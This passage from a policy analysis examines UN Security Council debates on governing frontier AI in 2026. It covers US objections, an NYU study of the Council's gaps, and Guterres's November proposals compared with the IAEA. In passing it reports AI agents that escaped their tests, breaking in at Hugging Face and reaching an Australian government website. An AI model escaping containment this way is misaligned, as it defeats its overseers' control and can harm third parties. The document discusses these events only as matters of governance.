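2. AI will bring growth "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", in Trump's words, so holding it back would be costly.
3. The United States leads China and means to keep its lead.
4. The country can manage the risks itself, without new laws specific to AI, and talks at the UN must not turn into rule by international bodies.

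Briefers speak before members, so most of the answers came before Kratsios spoke. On the first part, Kratsios is right that speed alone proves nothing. Barrot's answer was that companies are building systems faster than anyone learns to understand and control them. If researchers could show that understanding was keeping up, his condition would permit rapid development. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence, and the common tests that Altman and Amodei wanted would supply some of it. The United States could accept such tests without committing to a pause.

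Britain answered the second part by saying that the benefits depend on regulation. This is plausible for hospitals or banks, which may not buy a system they cannot trust, but less convincing for a country whose AI companies are growing quickly without much regulation. A better reply is that a permanent loss of control would destroy the benefits too, so a delay of a year or two could be worthwhile even if the risk were small. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such a loss.

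Altman addressed the race with China by telling the Council that rival countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to Reuters. His audience would have thought of nuclear arms control, which the superpowers negotiated while each tried to stay ahead. China's support for a global framework suggests it would at least talk. But it doesn't show that China would open its data centres to inspectors, and the United States has good reason to want proof before it gives up any of its lead.

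On the fourth part, Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat that "none can contain alone". Amodei said, "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone." The summer's events partly support them, because agents built in California reached an Australian government website. But American companies built those agents, and American law could have required the companies to contain them better, which nobody in the chamber pointed out. Since most of the world's frontier computing power is in the United States, a strict American law would probably prevent more accidents than anything the UN could agree on soon.

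That makes national control a serious alternative to global governance, but only if a government is willing to exercise it. Trump thought the United States needed no new AI-specific regulation. It is hard to defend rejecting international rules in favor of national ones while also declining to write the national ones. A domestic licensing law would make the American position much stronger.

The meeting produced no resolution or presidential statement, which is normal for a briefing. Barrot nevertheless called it the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". Past events give little reason to believe this, since the United States had reversed its position on the Council's role in AI within nine months.

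### New York University's study of the Council

On 2 September, three weeks before the French meeting, the Council held an informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Members use this format to talk with outsiders in private, and it produces no formal decisions. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, cites the dialogue as a sign of growing interest. It argues that the Council has heard many warnings about AI but has no regular way to act on them.

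The Center's researchers identified five gaps:

- The Council has no structured access to technical experts on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It has not worked out when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding that unlocks its strongest powers.
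- It has fallen behind other UN bodies in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The third gap is especially relevant to loss of control. The Council usually directs sanctions and demands at whoever ordered an attack, but nobody ordered the break-in at Hugging Face. The Council could instead address the government of the country where the company operates. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. After the summer of 2026, a government could no longer easily claim not to know that AI agents might escape their tests. But that government would usually be the United States or China, and either could veto the demand.

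The researchers considered a new subsidiary body or agenda item unrealistic because the permanent members lack the necessary consensus. Nine votes might be enough, since such decisions are normally procedural, but a body that a permanent member refused to work with could achieve little. The Center therefore recommended adapting existing tools: recurring briefings on AI, attention to AI in discussions of each conflict, experts who monitor violations involving technology, and a clearer understanding of Article 39. It expected less resistance to using AI in peace operations than to regulating military AI.

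This is sound advice about AI in war, the study's main subject. It is less useful to anyone worried about frontier training, which takes place far from any conflict on the Council's agenda. A clearer reading of Article 39 would still help. If members agreed in advance that an uncontrolled AI system spreading across borders would threaten the peace, they could act in hours instead of first debating their authority.

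The researchers also argued that debates matter even when they produce no decisions. When states repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, the Assembly and official reports, they may gradually help create customary international law. Such law binds states without a treaty once they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required.

This argument is the best evidence for Kratsios's fear of drift, since talk could eventually become law this way. It also helps explain why the United States objects even to speeches, because a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming is generally exempt from it. But the risk that custom will limit American work on frontier AI is remote. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a new custom needs practice that includes the states whose interests are specially affected. The United States and China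 are plainly such states for frontier AI, and neither has a practice of limiting it. Human control over weapons is more likely to become custom, because far more governments already claim to observe it.

### Guterres's proposals of 24 November

The Council returned to AI on 24 November in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres asked countries to agree on "common baselines" for frontier systems, shared ways of assessing and checking the dangers, and safeguards that match them. He also wanted countries to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

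A baseline sets minimum requirements. Governments could agree, for example, that every developer must protect its model's weights from theft and test its agents on machines with no internet connection. A company that met both conditions could train a model of any size. A baseline would limit development if it set a condition for starting, such as Altman's strong case for human control. Guterres left governments to choose between these two kinds of baseline.

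In 2023 he had favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. The table compares his November proposals with what that agency has.

| What inspectors need | The IAEA | Guterres's proposals in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule to check | For most states, the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons | Common baselines, with their content still to be agreed |
| A way to measure | Accounts of nuclear material, checked by inspectors' own measurements | Common methods, still to be agreed |
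| A right of entry | Safeguards agreements with states | Not specified |
| Independent staff | The agency's own inspectors | Independent oversight, by a body he did not name |
| Somewhere to report a breach | The Board of Governors, and then the Security Council | Not specified |

He was therefore asking governments to settle what inspectors would check, and how, before deciding whether to have inspectors. That order is sensible, because inspectors need rules to check against and a way to measure compliance. It also makes the proposals easier to accept, but easier to weaken. "Independent oversight" could mean international inspectors in a data centre in Texas, or a panel that reviews whether American officials have checked it, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. The panel would be less intrusive and would fit Russia's demand for national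 control, but it would work only in countries that have a regulator to audit.

Guterres was bolder about companies. He said the public trusts aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account", and that the same standard must apply to AI. All three industries require permission, but at different stages. An aircraft manufacturer can design a new airliner freely but needs a certificate before it carries passengers. A drug company usually needs approval before it tries a new medicine on people, and again before selling it. A nuclear operator generally needs a licence before it builds the reactor. An AI company would need a licence to release a system under rules like aviation's, and to train one under rules like nuclear energy's. Guterres may have meant only that companies should answer for harm, which liability law could achieve without licensing.

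He named three risks to peace and security: AI on the battlefield, AI-driven falsehoods, and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. On the third, he pointed to conflict over energy, water and minerals, and to the concentration of power in a few countries and companies. Loss of control, the reason for the September meeting, was not one of the three, and Xinhua's account of the speech includes nothing on the "pacing" he had called for in September. He told the Council it had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. This is closer to the question of AI development than a duty concerning weapons would be, but he did not ask the Council to slow the race.

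He repeated his call for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, three days after governments in Geneva had declined to promise one. He also said that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He wanted a specific rule on each of these subjects, but on frontier AI he was still asking governments to agree on how to measure the problem.

India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, responded by discussing uses of AI. He called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict and said that AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

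The permanent members' speeches in September are the best guide to how they would respond to the proposals on frontier systems. France and China had asked for a global framework, and Britain had asked for safety and transparency. All three could therefore accept common baselines in principle. Russia would want consensus and national control. The United States might accept common testing methods, which its companies had requested, but a multilateral framework with independent oversight is close to what Kratsios had warned against.

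Council members had meanwhile made a modest start on closing the first gap described in the New York University study. On 18 November they held the first meeting of an informal group of experts on how technology affects peace and security, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group resembles one Yi Zeng suggested in 2023. It can hear from engineers between crises and help diplomats understand test results, but it cannot make decisions for the Council.
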